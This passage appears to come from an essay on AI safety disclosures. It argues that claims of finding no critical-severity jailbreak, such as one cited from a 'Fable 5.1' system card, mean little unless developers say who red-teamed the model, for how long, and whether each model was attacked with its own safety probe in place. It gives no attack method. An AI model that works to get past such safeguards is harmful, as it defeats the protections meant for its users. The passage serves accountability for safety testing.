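Developers who report that testers found nothing should also describe the search. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring that is depends on who looked, for how long, and whether they attacked that model with its own probe in place. Testing each model with its own probe matters more as releases speed up, because red-team results for one model's probe don't automatically carry over to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, five months after Fable 5.
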